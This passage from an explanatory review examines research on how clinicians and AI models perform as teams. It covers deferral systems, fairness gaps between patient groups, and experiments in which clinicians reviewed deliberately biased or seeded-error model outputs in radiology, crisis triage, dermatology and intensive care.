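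This is a worst-case result, so a rule can still work well in a particular hospital. It needs either independent errors or data on whether the reviewer or the model tends to be right when they disagree. Under the theorem, a reviewer can also safely overrule the model, but only when certain that it is wrong. That would catch blunders such as a report on the wrong patient's scan, but probably not the subtler errors behind most performance gaps.

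### Letting the model hand over cases

Computer scientists have built systems that use data on whether a model or a person tends to be right to choose which of them decides a case. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel describe a model that either makes the decision itself or passes the case to a person. Earlier systems gave the model a fixed penalty for each case it passed, which makes sense only if the person is equally accurate on every case. Madras and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with the person's likely error on that case. The model then learns to pass a case when the person would probably do better and to keep it otherwise, even if the model is unsure.

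Their example is melanoma without pigment. A model may be bad at detecting it, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should answer. The same applies to patient groups, since clinicians also perform worse on some groups than on others. If clinicians working alone were wrong about 25% of the patients in group B, sending them every patient in that group would raise the group's error rate from 20% to 25%.

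Madras and colleagues tested the method on court records and health insurance records, using a second computer model in place of the person. In one test on the health data, they flipped 30% of this stand-in's answers for men to make it unreliable for them. The system learned to send it fewer men's cases and more women's. The most accurate versions of the system were also the most accurate for their worst-served subgroup. These results are encouraging, but unlike a person, the stand-in doesn't get tired or change its habits.

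Most work on deferral assumes that a person's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases the system passes to them, but a user study in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) casts doubt on this. Participants who received mostly one class of case were less accurate on that class, perhaps because a long run of identical answers led them to switch to a wrong one. A radiologist who receives mainly the cases that are hard for a model may perform differently than she did on an ordinary list.

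A simpler arrangement has the model withhold its answer whenever its confidence is low, regardless of who takes over. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that this generally raises average accuracy but can widen the gaps between groups. If a model is confident in its wrong answers about patients in one group, it won't withhold them.

### Fair parts and unfair teams

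A fair model and a fair clinician can make an unfair team, as Charusaie and Samadi (2024) point out in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*. This can happen when their errors overlap more in one group than in another. Suppose the model and the clinician are each wrong about 20 of every 100 patients in both groups. In group A they are wrong about different patients, so a perfect system for choosing between them would make no errors. In group B they are wrong about the same patients, so even that system would make 20 errors per 100. The team would then have a 20-point performance gap between the groups, although neither the model nor the clinician has one alone. Charusaie and Samadi therefore train the model together with the rule for when to defer to the clinician, and limit the unfairness of the final decisions.

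Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove a more general result about teams made up of a person and an algorithm. They divide cases into types and assume that the team's average error on each type depends only on the person's and the algorithm's errors on that type, and lies somewhere between the two. Under these assumptions, if the team is more accurate overall than either member, it must have a higher average error than the person alone on at least one type of case.

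The proof is short. If every type gained from the algorithm, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on every type. The person's influence could then only make the algorithm's results worse, so the team couldn't beat the algorithm. One of their invented examples shows the loss, with lower numbers meaning smaller errors:

| | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.895 |
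| Type 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Type 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The team has the best average, but type 3 was better off with the person alone. The gap between the best-served and worst-served types is also wider with the team (0.845) than with the person alone (0.80) or the algorithm alone (0.83). According to Donahue and colleagues, the gap won't widen this way if the person is at least as good as the algorithm on either the team's best-served or worst-served type, and the algorithm is at least as good as the person on the other. Here the algorithm is better on both, so the condition isn't met.

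The types in this theorem needn't be groups of patients. If they are kinds of film, and each kind includes equal numbers of men and women, the loss doesn't have to fall on either sex. The second assumption also may not hold for a whole patient group, because a team can outperform both its members within a group by relying on each for different patients. Compensation is therefore still possible, but the theorem gives hospitals a reason to check which patients do worse when a team's average improves.

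Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show mathematically that hiding group membership from an algorithm so that it treats groups equally can increase the differences between groups in the decisions people make with its help. If a person wrongly believes that two groups differ a lot, a prediction that ignores group membership does not correct that belief. In their preliminary experiment, participants estimated test-takers' maths scores with the help of average scores. Participants rated women lower than men when the averages combined the sexes, but the difference disappeared when they saw separate averages for women and men.

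*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with models that offer a list of possible answers. Designing the lists to include the true answer equally often for every group widened the gaps between groups in people's decisions.

People may also follow good advice for one group and ignore it for another. Suppose clinicians alone refer 70% of the patients in A who need a specialist and 60% of those in B, and a new model recommends referral for 80% in both. If clinicians follow the model only for A, the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, work out which recommendations can never widen the gap, no matter which of them people follow. For every type of patient, the model must recommend referral in B at least as often as clinicians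 already refer there, and in A no more often than they do. The model's own gap must also be no larger than the clinicians'.

Ge and colleagues simulated the effect with sentencing records from 170 judges in Virginia, assuming the judges would follow new advice in the same pattern as the old. An algorithm that was fair by itself made racial gaps worse for 14% of the judges. With the safer design, the gap grew for only two judges, and negligibly. But in medicine, the same guarantee would stop a model from recommending more referrals in A even where clinicians miss patients who need a referral.

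## Do clinicians notice when a model is wrong about a particular group?

To close a performance gap between groups, clinicians usually have to correct a larger share of the model's errors in the group it serves worse. They are unlikely to do this unless they notice that its outputs about those patients are unreliable. In two experiments, researchers gave clinicians models that were deliberately biased about certain patients, without telling them about the bias. The clinicians' decisions took on the bias in both experiments, although in one this happened only when the software gave them instructions.

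### Pneumonia in everyone over 80

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of these experiments in *JAMA* in December 2023. They analysed answers from 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician worked through nine online vignettes, which gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was present, since a patient can have several of these at once. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI, the next six with it, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

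In three of the six AI cases, clinicians saw scores from a standard model that was reasonably accurate. In the other three, the researchers had corrupted the score for one disease. A copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah describes three corrupted versions. One always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The third rated COPD as highly likely whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one version, and the scores for the other two diseases stayed normal. Clinicians didn't know whether they were looking at standard or corrupted predictions.

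About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap over the X-ray that explained the model's scores. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses reported in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| No model (baseline) | 73% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. Most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have, matching the model's incorrect output. Without a model, these clinicians were right 73% of the time on the same kind of information, so they could diagnose the affected patients more accurately alone than when they reviewed a biased model's output.

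Suppose a hospital bought a tool that worked normally for most patients but overdiagnosed pneumonia in the very old. On these figures, its clinicians would be right about 76% of the time for most patients and 62% of the time for the oldest. These estimates are crude because the cases may not have been equally hard, and because the 11.3-point loss pools all three biases, one of which involves an image filter rather than a patient group. The loss also can't be turned into a correction rate, because the accuracy measure, as registered, counts all three diagnoses in each case, including the two for which the model worked normally. The measure may therefore understate how much accuracy fell on the third.

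Two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and fewer than a third had used decision-support tools before. Someone who doesn't know about such bias has little reason to connect a few surprising scores with the patients' age. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern.

### Why the heatmaps didn't help

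The heatmaps marked the regions of the X-ray that most affected the model's score. With the standard model, the colours could fall on the diseased part of the lung. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the team trained the biased pneumonia model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. The colours therefore fell on the collarbones, ribs and spine, where bone density shows a person's age. The heart failure version highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

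Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these heatmaps obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model wasn't working properly. But the heatmaps improved accuracy with the biased models by only about two percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's score, but not why. It doesn't show, for example, that the score is high because the patient is old. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician has to know what the colours stand for, notice that pneumonia doesn't show up in a highlighted collarbone, and conclude that the score is worthless. The clinician then has to set aside a score they have already seen and judge the case afresh. Jabbour similarly said in the University of Michigan article that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. A clinician who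 believes the model is generally sound may dismiss the odd colours as a quirk of the image.

The participants weren't radiologists, and the researchers accept that other clinicians might understand such explanations better. But some evidence suggests that specialists don't gain much from them either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added, a further gain too small to be statistically significant. Because the experiment tested whether heatmaps make a useful model more useful, it doesn't show whether they help clinicians notice a biased one.

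Jabbour's team also showed a heatmap only when the model's score for a disease was above 50 out of 100. If a model wrongly gave a low score, the clinician would see no misplaced colours to raise suspicion. When Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero, they found that it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. All three biases in Jabbour's experiment made the model overdiagnose disease, so the experiment doesn't show how clinicians respond when a model misses disease in a particular group.

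These results cast doubt on American regulators' reliance on clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation. Michael Sjoding, one of the study's senior authors, told Axios that explaining a model's reasoning is a good aim but is "not necessarily going to mitigate a potential, systemic problem". The FDA's exemption doesn't cover X-ray software, and a written reason may be easier to check than a patch of colour, but clinicians still have to recognise when a written reason is bad.

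### The same bias as an order and as a flag

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) studied race and religion and varied the wording of the advice. They had 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

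Some participants decided without AI. The rest saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Another version treated the groups alike. The advice was either a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or a flag that marked the call as a risk for violence. Each of these participants saw only one version and one style.

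The table shows the results for clinicians as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If clinicians called the police for 20% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 28% of African-American men. The last column shows how much advice to call the police raised the odds that clinicians did so. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| What clinicians saw | African-American men, compared with white men | Muslim men, compared with men of unstated religion | Effect of advice to call the police |
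|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | – |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 |

Without AI, clinicians showed no detectable bias. With biased recommendations, they called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. They followed biased recommendations about as readily as unbiased ones (2.82 against 2.74), so they showed no sign of noticing the bias. Their training didn't protect them much either, since the figures for people without it were similar (1.55 for African-American men and 1.72 for Muslim men).

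The flags didn't produce a significant disparity. Adam and colleagues suggest that recommendations encouraged people to defer to the model, while flags left them room to use their own judgement. But that doesn't explain why clinicians tended to follow the unbiased model's flags (1.57) and not the biased model's (0.87). The researchers aren't certain why, but they note that the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call so many times.

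If that account is right, the clinicians were reacting to the number of alarms and may not have noticed which patients the alarms were about. Reacting to the number wouldn't help them catch a model that raises too few alarms for one group. It also might not help them catch a model that raises too many for a small group, because the total would hardly change.

The case for flags is weaker than it looks in the table. For African-American men, the biased recommendation had a significant effect and the biased flag didn't, but a rough comparison of the two confidence intervals shows that chance could easily explain the difference (p is about 0.25). For Muslim men, the difference is harder to attribute to chance (p is about 0.03). The contrast between biased and unbiased flags, which the researchers' account is meant to explain, is borderline (p is about 0.05). The evidence is much clearer that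 clinicians followed biased flags less than they followed biased recommendations.

People may also ignore correct flags. The participants without clinical training paid little attention to flags whether or not the model was biased. Clinicians did respond to unbiased flags, but less than to unbiased recommendations. A hospital that switched from recommendations to flags might therefore avoid some of the harm of bad advice but also lose some of the benefit of good advice.

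Adam and colleagues measured whether decisions differed between groups but didn't score them as right or wrong, so this experiment doesn't give a correction rate either. They also warn that the clinicians may have been more biased than they seemed. One summary mentioned that the man avoided alcohol "as he is a practicing Muslim", and an explicit label like this may make people watch for bias in a way that a name or an accent would not.

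### How far the two experiments can be trusted

Both experiments used written cases instead of real patients. Clinicians may take more care when a mistake would hurt someone, and at the bedside they can collect information that a written case leaves out. But they also have less time there. In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Rohan Khera of Yale and his co-authors expected time pressure to make automation bias worse. They also pointed out that relying on a model can benefit patients where it performs well and harm them where it doesn't. Clinicians who trust a model equally for everyone will therefore tend to make less accurate decisions for the groups where the model is less accurate.

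The models were artificial. A rule that finds pneumonia in every patient over 80 is far cruder than the bias of any product a hospital is likely to buy, so it should be easier to spot, which makes the clinicians' failure to spot it more worrying. However, such a rule also gives bad advice more often than a real model would, so real performance gaps would probably do less damage per patient than the 11-point loss implies. Still, the loss can't be explained entirely by the errors being invented. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), the same team later found that a trained model's own mistakes, which weren't tied to a patient group, cut treatment accuracy from 62% to 50%.

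GPT-2 is very old for a language model, and a current one is unlikely to have such a blatant bias. When Young and Matthews audited 17 models on pain treatment in 2026, the few racial differences that survived correction within a single model favoured Black patients. A clinician who expects AI to undertreat Black patients might therefore correct such a model in the wrong direction. Young and Matthews couldn't rule out larger differences in opioid decisions, because one of their two studies was too imprecise to exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points.

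Participants also could not learn from experience where the models were wrong, because neither experiment told them how their patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, July 2026) reports two experiments that gave physicians this feedback. Physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine, and saw after each case whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, the medicine worked equally well in both groups, and the physicians saw enough results to tell that the labels were meaningless. They still judged the medicine highly effective for the "sensitive" patients and only moderately effective for the others. In the second experiment, the medicine had no effect on anyone, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

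Aranzazu Viñas attributes this partly to causal illusion, the tendency to see a causal link where there is none, according to Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026). The team had found much the same in people without medical training. It accepts that the effect may be weaker in real practice, especially in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment. The AI had also invented the groups in these experiments, so they were not familiar ones such as women or older patients. Still, immediate feedback on every case wasn't enough for the physicians, and most doctors get less feedback than that about an AI tool.

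### Newer models and other professions

A more recent trial with a language model looks much more encouraging. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played from the same script by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions about the case, saw or asked for advice from GPT-4, and could then change their answers. Their scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the gap in the Black woman's favour hardly changed.

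GPT-4's advice in this trial didn't vary with the patient's race or sex, so the physicians had no group-specific error to catch. They appeared about equally willing to accept good advice for both patients, though the trial tested only one case, with 25 physicians per patient. If the advice had been worse for one of the patients, physicians who accepted it just as willingly could have made worse decisions for that patient.

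Researchers have also tested biased AI in hiring. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants repeatedly chose three of five job candidates to interview, with advice from simulated language models that had racial preferences. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and details such as names signalled their race, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the 528 participants followed the advice up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) ran an experiment on hiring and lending with human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were just as likely to follow an AI that hadn't been programmed for fairness as one that had.

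But some reviewers reduce the bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined recruiters who received a list of candidates from an AI and could also search for candidates themselves. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699 on a gender fairness scale where higher is better. The recruiters' selections from those recommendations scored 0.791, which closed about four fifths of the gap between the AI and recruiters who searched without it, who scored 0.813.

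One possible reason is that a recruiter can see a whole list of candidates at once, while a doctor usually sees one patient at a time. If nearly all the candidates are men, the imbalance is obvious, and the recruiter can look for women. But a high pneumonia score for one 84-year-old looks reasonable, and the error becomes obvious only when someone compares the scores of many patients over 80 with whether they had pneumonia.

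## Can decisions become less equal even when the model is equally accurate?

In the experiments with biased models, the inequality came from the software, but clinicians can also introduce it. A clinician who can judge a model's advice better for some patients than for others may make unequal decisions even when the advice is equally accurate for all of them. The clearest evidence comes from dermatology, where the same disease can look quite different on light and dark skin.

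### Clinicians' own performance gaps

*Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of how well doctors or medical students diagnose skin disease on light skin and on skin of colour. Accuracy was lower on skin of colour in 11 of the studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two. Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Half of the studies tested medical students, and only three looked at misdiagnosis in real patients. None took place where most patients have skin of colour, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from lack of practice and how much from diseases being harder to see on darker skin. A few diseases are diagnosed more accurately on skin of colour, including tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes the skin's pigment and seems to be easier to recognise on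 darker skin.

Such gaps also occur outside dermatology. The radiologists whom Yang and colleagues compared with CheXzero had them, though their gaps were smaller than the model's.

### A fair model and a wider gap

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) measured how physicians who are less accurate on dark skin than on light skin are affected by help from a model that is almost equally accurate on both. The researchers recruited 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians for an online experiment with 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases. The physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph they saw. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin, defined as the two darkest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification of skin.

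Without help, dermatologists included the right disease among their three diagnoses for 38% of the images, and primary-care physicians did so for 19%. Both figures are low partly because the physicians had a single photograph, no medical history and no list of answers to choose from. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin. The gap was far larger for some diseases, such as Lyme disease, which dermatologists ranked first 20 points less often on dark skin. Its bull's-eye rash is red or pink on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin. Experience with dark skin seems to matter, since the gap was seven points among primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients.

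Whenever a physician's answer differed from the model's, the physician saw the model's suggestion and could put it first, add it to their list of diagnoses or ignore it. The researchers randomly gave each physician one of two versions of the model. For the eight diseases that made up most of the set, the ordinary version correctly diagnosed 58% of the dark-skin images and 56% of the light-skin images. To imitate a better future model, the researchers made the other version by replacing most of the wrong suggestions with right ones, which raised accuracy across all the images from 47% to 84%, again with little difference between skin tones.

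On the eight main diseases, the ordinary version raised the share of leading diagnoses that were correct from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians. But the gap in primary-care physicians' accuracy between patients with light and dark skin grew by five percentage points, from about three to about eight. By these figures, their accuracy still improved for patients with dark skin, but by roughly six points, compared with roughly eleven for patients with light skin.

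Groh and colleagues found no significant widening of the gap for dermatologists, and estimated the change at about one point. The difference between the two professions could easily be chance for the leading diagnosis (p = 0.23), but it was larger and statistically significant when the researchers counted the whole list of diagnoses (p = 0.03).

Referral might make up for some of this in practice. The primary-care physicians said they would refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist 4.4 points more often than patients with light skin, and dermatologists working alone were five points more accurate than primary-care physicians using the ordinary model. But for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can be fatal, both groups said they would request a biopsy less often on dark skin.

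### Why generalists gained less on dark skin

Groh and colleagues offer a possible explanation. The model prompts physicians to consider diseases that they can't rule out, and generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. If so, generalists would be more likely to accept wrong suggestions when the patient has dark skin.

Wrong suggestions can't fully explain the wider gap, though. The gap also widened by five points when an answer counted as right if the disease appeared anywhere in the physician's three diagnoses or in a suggestion the physician had added to them. Adding a wrong suggestion to a list doesn't remove the right disease from it, so on that measure the gap can only have grown because suggestions gave the primary-care physicians fewer new right answers on dark skin. Either they rejected more of the correct suggestions, or the model was more often right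 about cases they had already diagnosed. The second explanation would require an extreme overlap, because they had diagnosed so few cases themselves. Doctors who can't rule out a wrong suggestion because they don't know how a disease looks on dark skin may also fail to recognise a right one.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 57 of every 100 patients in both groups, while doctors alone correctly diagnose 14 of every 100 with light skin and 11 of every 100 with dark skin. Suppose also that the doctors' errors are unrelated to the model's and that doctors never give up a correct diagnosis. Take-up is the share of correct suggestions that doctors adopt when their own diagnosis was wrong.

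| | Take-up, light skin | Take-up, dark skin | Right, light skin | Right, dark skin | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | – | – | 14% | 11% | 3 |
| Low take-up in both groups | 20% | 20% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 2.7 |
| Lower take-up on dark skin | 20% | 10% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 7.7 |
| High take-up in both groups | 80% | 80% | 53.2% | 51.6% | 1.6 |

If doctors accepted the model's advice half as often on dark skin as on light skin, that alone would produce roughly the accuracy gap that Groh and colleagues observed. If they accepted it equally often, the gap would shrink, because doctors have more errors of their own to correct on dark skin. As doctors follow the model more closely, their accuracy gap approaches the model's.

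A more accurate model doesn't solve the problem if take-up stays unequal. If a model were right about 83 of every 100 patients and take-up were 20% and 10%, the gap would be almost ten points. But doctors may follow a model more when they can see that it is usually right. Groh and colleagues showed participants the correct diagnosis after every image. On the 236 images where both versions made the same suggestion, primary-care physicians changed their answers in 54% of cases with the ordinary version and 61% with the improved one.

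Whether clinicians accept a model's suggestions also depends on non-medical factors, such as the order of buttons on the screen. Moving the button for replacing the leading diagnosis from the top of the options to the bottom lowered assisted accuracy by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 points for primary-care physicians. The button order had no significant effect on the accuracy gap between skin tones.

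### How often physicians gave up a correct diagnosis

When the model was wrong, physicians in the same experiment replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases, so the model's help came with little new harm overall. But that percentage is out of all cases with a wrong suggestion, and in most of them the physician had no correct diagnosis to lose. If primary-care physicians were right in about 13% of these cases beforehand, their average for the eight main diseases, they may have given up as many as one in seven of their correct diagnoses. For dermatologists, who started at 27%, the equivalent figure is about one in fourteen.

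Physicians were more likely to accept the model's errors when all three of their own diagnoses were wrong. In these cases, dermatologists ranked an incorrect suggestion from the model first 10% of the time, and primary-care physicians did so 14% of the time. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't lower accuracy, but it can lead to a more harmful treatment.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology written questions and then showed them a language model's answers with cited sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, physicians abandoned the right answer 17 times (35%). In 15 of those 17 cases, they had judged that at least one of the cited sources supported the model's answer.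 Chanda and colleagues didn't compare groups of patients, so we can't tell from their results whether physicians abandon right answers more often when the patient has dark skin.

### Equal advice about chest pain

In the chest-pain trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4's advice was the same for the white man and the Black woman, so any difference in how much it helped would have come from the physicians. All the physicians read an identical prepared answer for two of the four questions and typed their own questions to GPT-4 for the other two. Accuracy rose by about 18 points for each patient, and a test found no sign of a difference between the two gains (p = 0.88).

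With 25 physicians per patient, the trial could have detected a large difference but not a moderate one. The average physician got about 0.7 more questions right after the advice. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 0.75 questions, which seems plausible for a four-question test, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about ten percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a widening of five points, like the one Groh and colleagues found.

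The study's other limit is that every physician judged the same case, which recruiting more physicians would not have changed. The study could not have detected a difference that appears only with other symptoms or a less obvious treatment. The patients also differed in both race and sex, so an effect of one could have hidden an opposite effect of the other. The physicians started out more accurate about the Black woman, whereas an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that such bias isn't consistent.

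The two experiments' results may also differ because of what the physicians had to judge. The man and the woman described their symptoms in the same words and had the same heart tracing, so physicians could use the same knowledge to evaluate the advice for both, whereas judging a rash on dark skin requires extra knowledge. If this explains the difference, unequal gains are most likely where the signs of a disease vary between groups and clinicians have learned those signs mainly from one group. No experiment has tested this directly.

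### Results from breast screening

Newer mammography studies report results by patient group on a much larger scale. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system in use at five American practices. The evaluation included 208,891 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Large AI breast cancer screening trial increases detection rate*. Allegretto reports in *AI-driven workflow delivers equitable breast cancer care* that the system increased cancer detection and reduced disparities by race and breast density. This is valuable evidence from ordinary care that such a system can help different groups, though Wakelin works for DeepHealth, whose system it is. A higher detection rate also doesn't show how many cancers radiologists still missed in each group.

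Two British studies found little evidence that AI reads mammograms less accurately for particular groups of women. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) used 306,839 past mammograms to simulate AI as an independent second reader, and found that this did at least as well as two human readers in every group by age, breast density and ethnicity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared AI with the first human reader and found no notable differences between groups. Some groups had few cancers, however, which made their estimates imprecise. For women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference. In both studies, the AI and the human read the mammograms separately, so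 the comparisons can't show whether radiologists respond differently to the same advice about different women.

### When help narrows a gap

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results than Groh and colleagues found, from a similar experiment that several of the same researchers worked on. In it, 153 primary-care physicians each diagnosed 12 photographs, with and without a model whose suggestions were right about 79% of the time. With the model, the share of leading diagnoses that were correct rose from 11.5% to 33%, and the accuracy gap between light and dark skin fell from 4.6 percentage points to 2.9. Neither gap was statistically significant, and the confidence interval for the gap with the model ran from 1.8 points in favour of dark skin to 7.6 in favour of light skin, so the model may have narrowed the gap, left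 it unchanged or widened it.

Xu and colleagues also tested 623 people without medical training, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their gap fell from 3.3 points to 1.7. These participants relied heavily on the model, and wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 15 to 21 points, depending on how the software explained its suggestions. Heavy reliance makes people's answers more like the model's. This can narrow a gap if the model is fair, but it would pass on an unfair model's gap, as happened when clinicians followed biased scores and recommendations.

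The physicians seemed to avoid this danger, as wrong suggestions hardly changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protects physicians, and they found that medical students relied on the model more. But the physicians were right about only 11.5% of cases on their own, so their accuracy couldn't fall much. The result is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle wrong advice on diseases they usually recognise.

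Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Groh and colleagues to the model's accuracy. They report that the improved model in the earlier experiment also narrowed the primary-care physicians' gap, whereas the ordinary one widened it. This makes sense if physicians trust an accurate model enough to follow its suggestions even when they can't judge them. Accuracy would then help both by providing more correct suggestions and by making take-up more equal.

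A hospital shouldn't expect the same result from a similar model. Xu and colleagues trained theirs to perform evenly across skin tones, but on the four main diseases in their test data it was right about 49% of the time on light skin and 43% on dark skin. They then selected photographs so that the physicians would see accurate and evenly balanced suggestions. In a clinic, doctors would have used the model on whichever patients came in, so its advice would have been less accurate, especially for patients with dark skin.

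## When do clinicians catch a model's errors, and when do they miss them?

In the skin-disease experiments, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion sometimes kept their own correct diagnosis and sometimes gave it up. To find out why, researchers often insert wrong outputs on purpose, called seeded errors. Most of the experiments below study errors in general and don't compare groups of patients, so any conclusion about a particular group is an inference.

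### Dangerous doses in intensive care

Clinicians did best in a simulated intensive care ward in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient was a mannequin with a monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses and chose again. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the doses the AI recommended.

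The researchers made up all the recommendations. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which gave far too much or too little of one or both drugs. Over 228 trials, physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting trials where physicians only asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the first figure to 92%. This slightly overstates how well errors were caught, because physicians had wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, and a senior colleague can also accept bad advice.

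The AI's unsafe recommendations in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) were very large errors. Among the 19 physicians whose eye movements the equipment could record, a physician's first choice of noradrenaline dose was typically 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute from the group's average. The unsafe recommendations were on average 0.30 from the physician's final dose, more than seven times as far. Festor and colleagues accept that such extreme doses may have made physicians look better at stopping errors than they would with less extreme ones.

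Other features of the experiment also helped. The physicians had chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's, and had no time limit. They also knew that the tool had done well on old records but nobody had evaluated it prospectively, on new patients as they came in.

The eye-tracking data suggest that the physicians caught errors mainly by comparing the recommended dose with the one they already had in mind. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient any more than they did after safe advice. They also didn't look significantly more at the four explanations on the screen, such as the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation, though the sample was too small to rule out an increase. Comparing doses is quick and works well when the recommended dose is far too high, but it won't reveal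 an error that agrees with the physician's own judgement.

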